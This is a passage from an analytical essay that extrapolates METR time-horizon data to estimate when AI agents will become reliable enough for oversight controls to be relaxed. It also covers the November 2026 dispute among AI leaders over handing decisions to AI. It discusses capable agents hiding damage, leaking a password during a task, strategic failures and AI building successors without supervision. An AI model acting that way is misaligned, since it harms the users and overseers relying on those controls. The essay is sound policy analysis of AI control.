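*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, suggests that progress sped up from 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small part of their computing power. Once reinforcement learning used a large part, companies could no longer scale it up so easily, so the essay forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 to its earlier doubling time of seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

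METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR hasn't fitted a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

There is also evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR studied one company and did not measure progress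 on the time-horizon scale, so the 1.8-month row is only a rough conversion. Outsiders also can't check the result well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The slope β could also change. Commenters on the essay noticed that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower growth while 50% horizons kept growing quickly. If agents get better at long tasks but still fail almost as often on short ones, β falls. With β at 0.6 instead of 0.815, reaching 99.9% success on one-hour tasks would take 41 months instead of 25.

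### Cleaner tasks and a different kind of failure

If the true starting horizon is 2.3 times lower, the size of the possible error in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, every date moves only about four months later. Starting from results on real work changes the dates more. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, so 2.5 hours may be a better starting horizon for that work. Going from 2.5 to 40 hours takes four doublings, or 14 months at the current pace.

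But progress on real work may be slower than the current pace. According to Naam, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that is right, the delay gets longer every month. Impossible or vague requests would also keep success below the highest rates in the table, however capable the agent is.

Failing a task is also different from causing harm. If only 1 in 100 failures is harmful, an agent with 99.9% success causes harm in 1 task out of 100,000. A control meant to prevent harm could then become unnecessary before the agent is very reliable at its job. The control could also still be needed once the agent is very reliable, because an agent can complete a task and leak a password along the way. The extrapolation doesn't apply to strategic failures, which METR's success rates don't measure.

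These dates are therefore best treated as forecasts of when agents will succeed on clean, checkable tasks. They are weak evidence of when companies could safely remove the controls on an agent that can delete a database.

### Will better agents need less control?

One view is that agents will become more reliable as they become more capable. Under constant hazard, each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate on short tasks, and under the logistic curve it cuts that rate by about 43%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to keep growing at a similar pace. If this holds, a control that is worth using today will stop being worth using within a few years, even without research aimed specifically at reliability. The Princeton team's results are evidence against this view, since newer models were more accurate but only slightly more consistent.

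Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, is less optimistic about the pace. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that each additional nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

His argument is closer to the extrapolation than it seems, because both assume that every nine takes the same amount of time, though they differ on how long. At Tesla's pace, each nine takes 20 to 30 months, so going from 99.9% to 99.9999% would take five to seven and a half years, rather than the extrapolation's three to four. AI companies may go faster than Tesla did, because the same work per nine takes less time when budgets grow and agents do part of the research. But agents, unlike driving software,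 are used for many different jobs, and each new use can bring its own rare failures.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton tests, expect oversight to last for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that how fast a technology spreads depends on how fast people, organizations and laws adapt, which they do much more slowly than laboratory research advances. Safety requirements slow adoption further in high-stakes work. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, much as factory workers went from doing tasks by hand to operating machines. Kapoor was unsurprised that agents did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America.

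Auto mode is a partial counterexample to the essay. Anthropic changed one default setting, and approval prompts disappeared for most individual users without any institution adapting. Large organizations still had to switch auto mode on themselves, which fits the essay better. Oversight will probably last longest where someone other than the supplier has to agree to remove it, such as a regulator, an insurer or a company's security department.

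Others argue that more capable agents need more control. Such agents may fail less often, but they can do more damage and hide it better. If an agent fails a tenth as often and each failure does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage is ten times higher. OpenAI extended its monitoring for GPT-6 Astra even though that model had received fewer serious flags than its predecessor, a decision consistent with this argument. OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision, and it says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems.

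This argument seems right for agents whose access grows with their abilities. It is weaker for a fixed job, because a better model that processes refunds under the same daily limit can't lose more money than the old one.

How long a control remains worth using depends partly on its cost. Suppose a failure would cost $1 million. A human review that costs $3 and catches 80% of failures is worth paying for until the failure rate falls below about 1 in 270,000. A permission check in ordinary software might cost a tenth of a cent and catch 90%, which would make it worthwhile until the rate falls below 1 in 900 million. Even if agents improve as fast as optimists expect, cheap software limits should remain worthwhile for years longer than human review.

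### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to AI. The dispute began on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). People familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

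Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want AI to make the decisions where lives are at stake, though society would need time to get used to this. He also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of handing decisions to AI compare it to adopting self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show these cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

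Leaders of rival companies took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". At a *New York Times* conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

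Anthropic disputed this description of its position. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if handing over power would be more efficient.

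Amodei said Axios had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He considers letting AI complete such tasks clearly desirable in many cases, but he would slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its own successors without enough human supervision. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

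The three executives' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. All three say that people should stay in control of society, and all three companies sell or develop agents that do more and more work alone. The executives also have commercial reasons for what they say in public. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and Mills reports that some AI leaders worry that talk of handing decisions over to AI adds to a public backlash.

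Amodei's distinction helps clarify what people can settle by measuring failure rates. In a task like driving, they can agree on what a failure is, count crashes and compare them with the human record. Amodei's objection to AI governing is about legitimacy, so no failure rate, however low, would answer it. Many decisions fall between these two cases. When an AI system chooses which patient receives a donated kidney, doctors can count the deaths that follow, but people can still disagree about whether the choice was fair.
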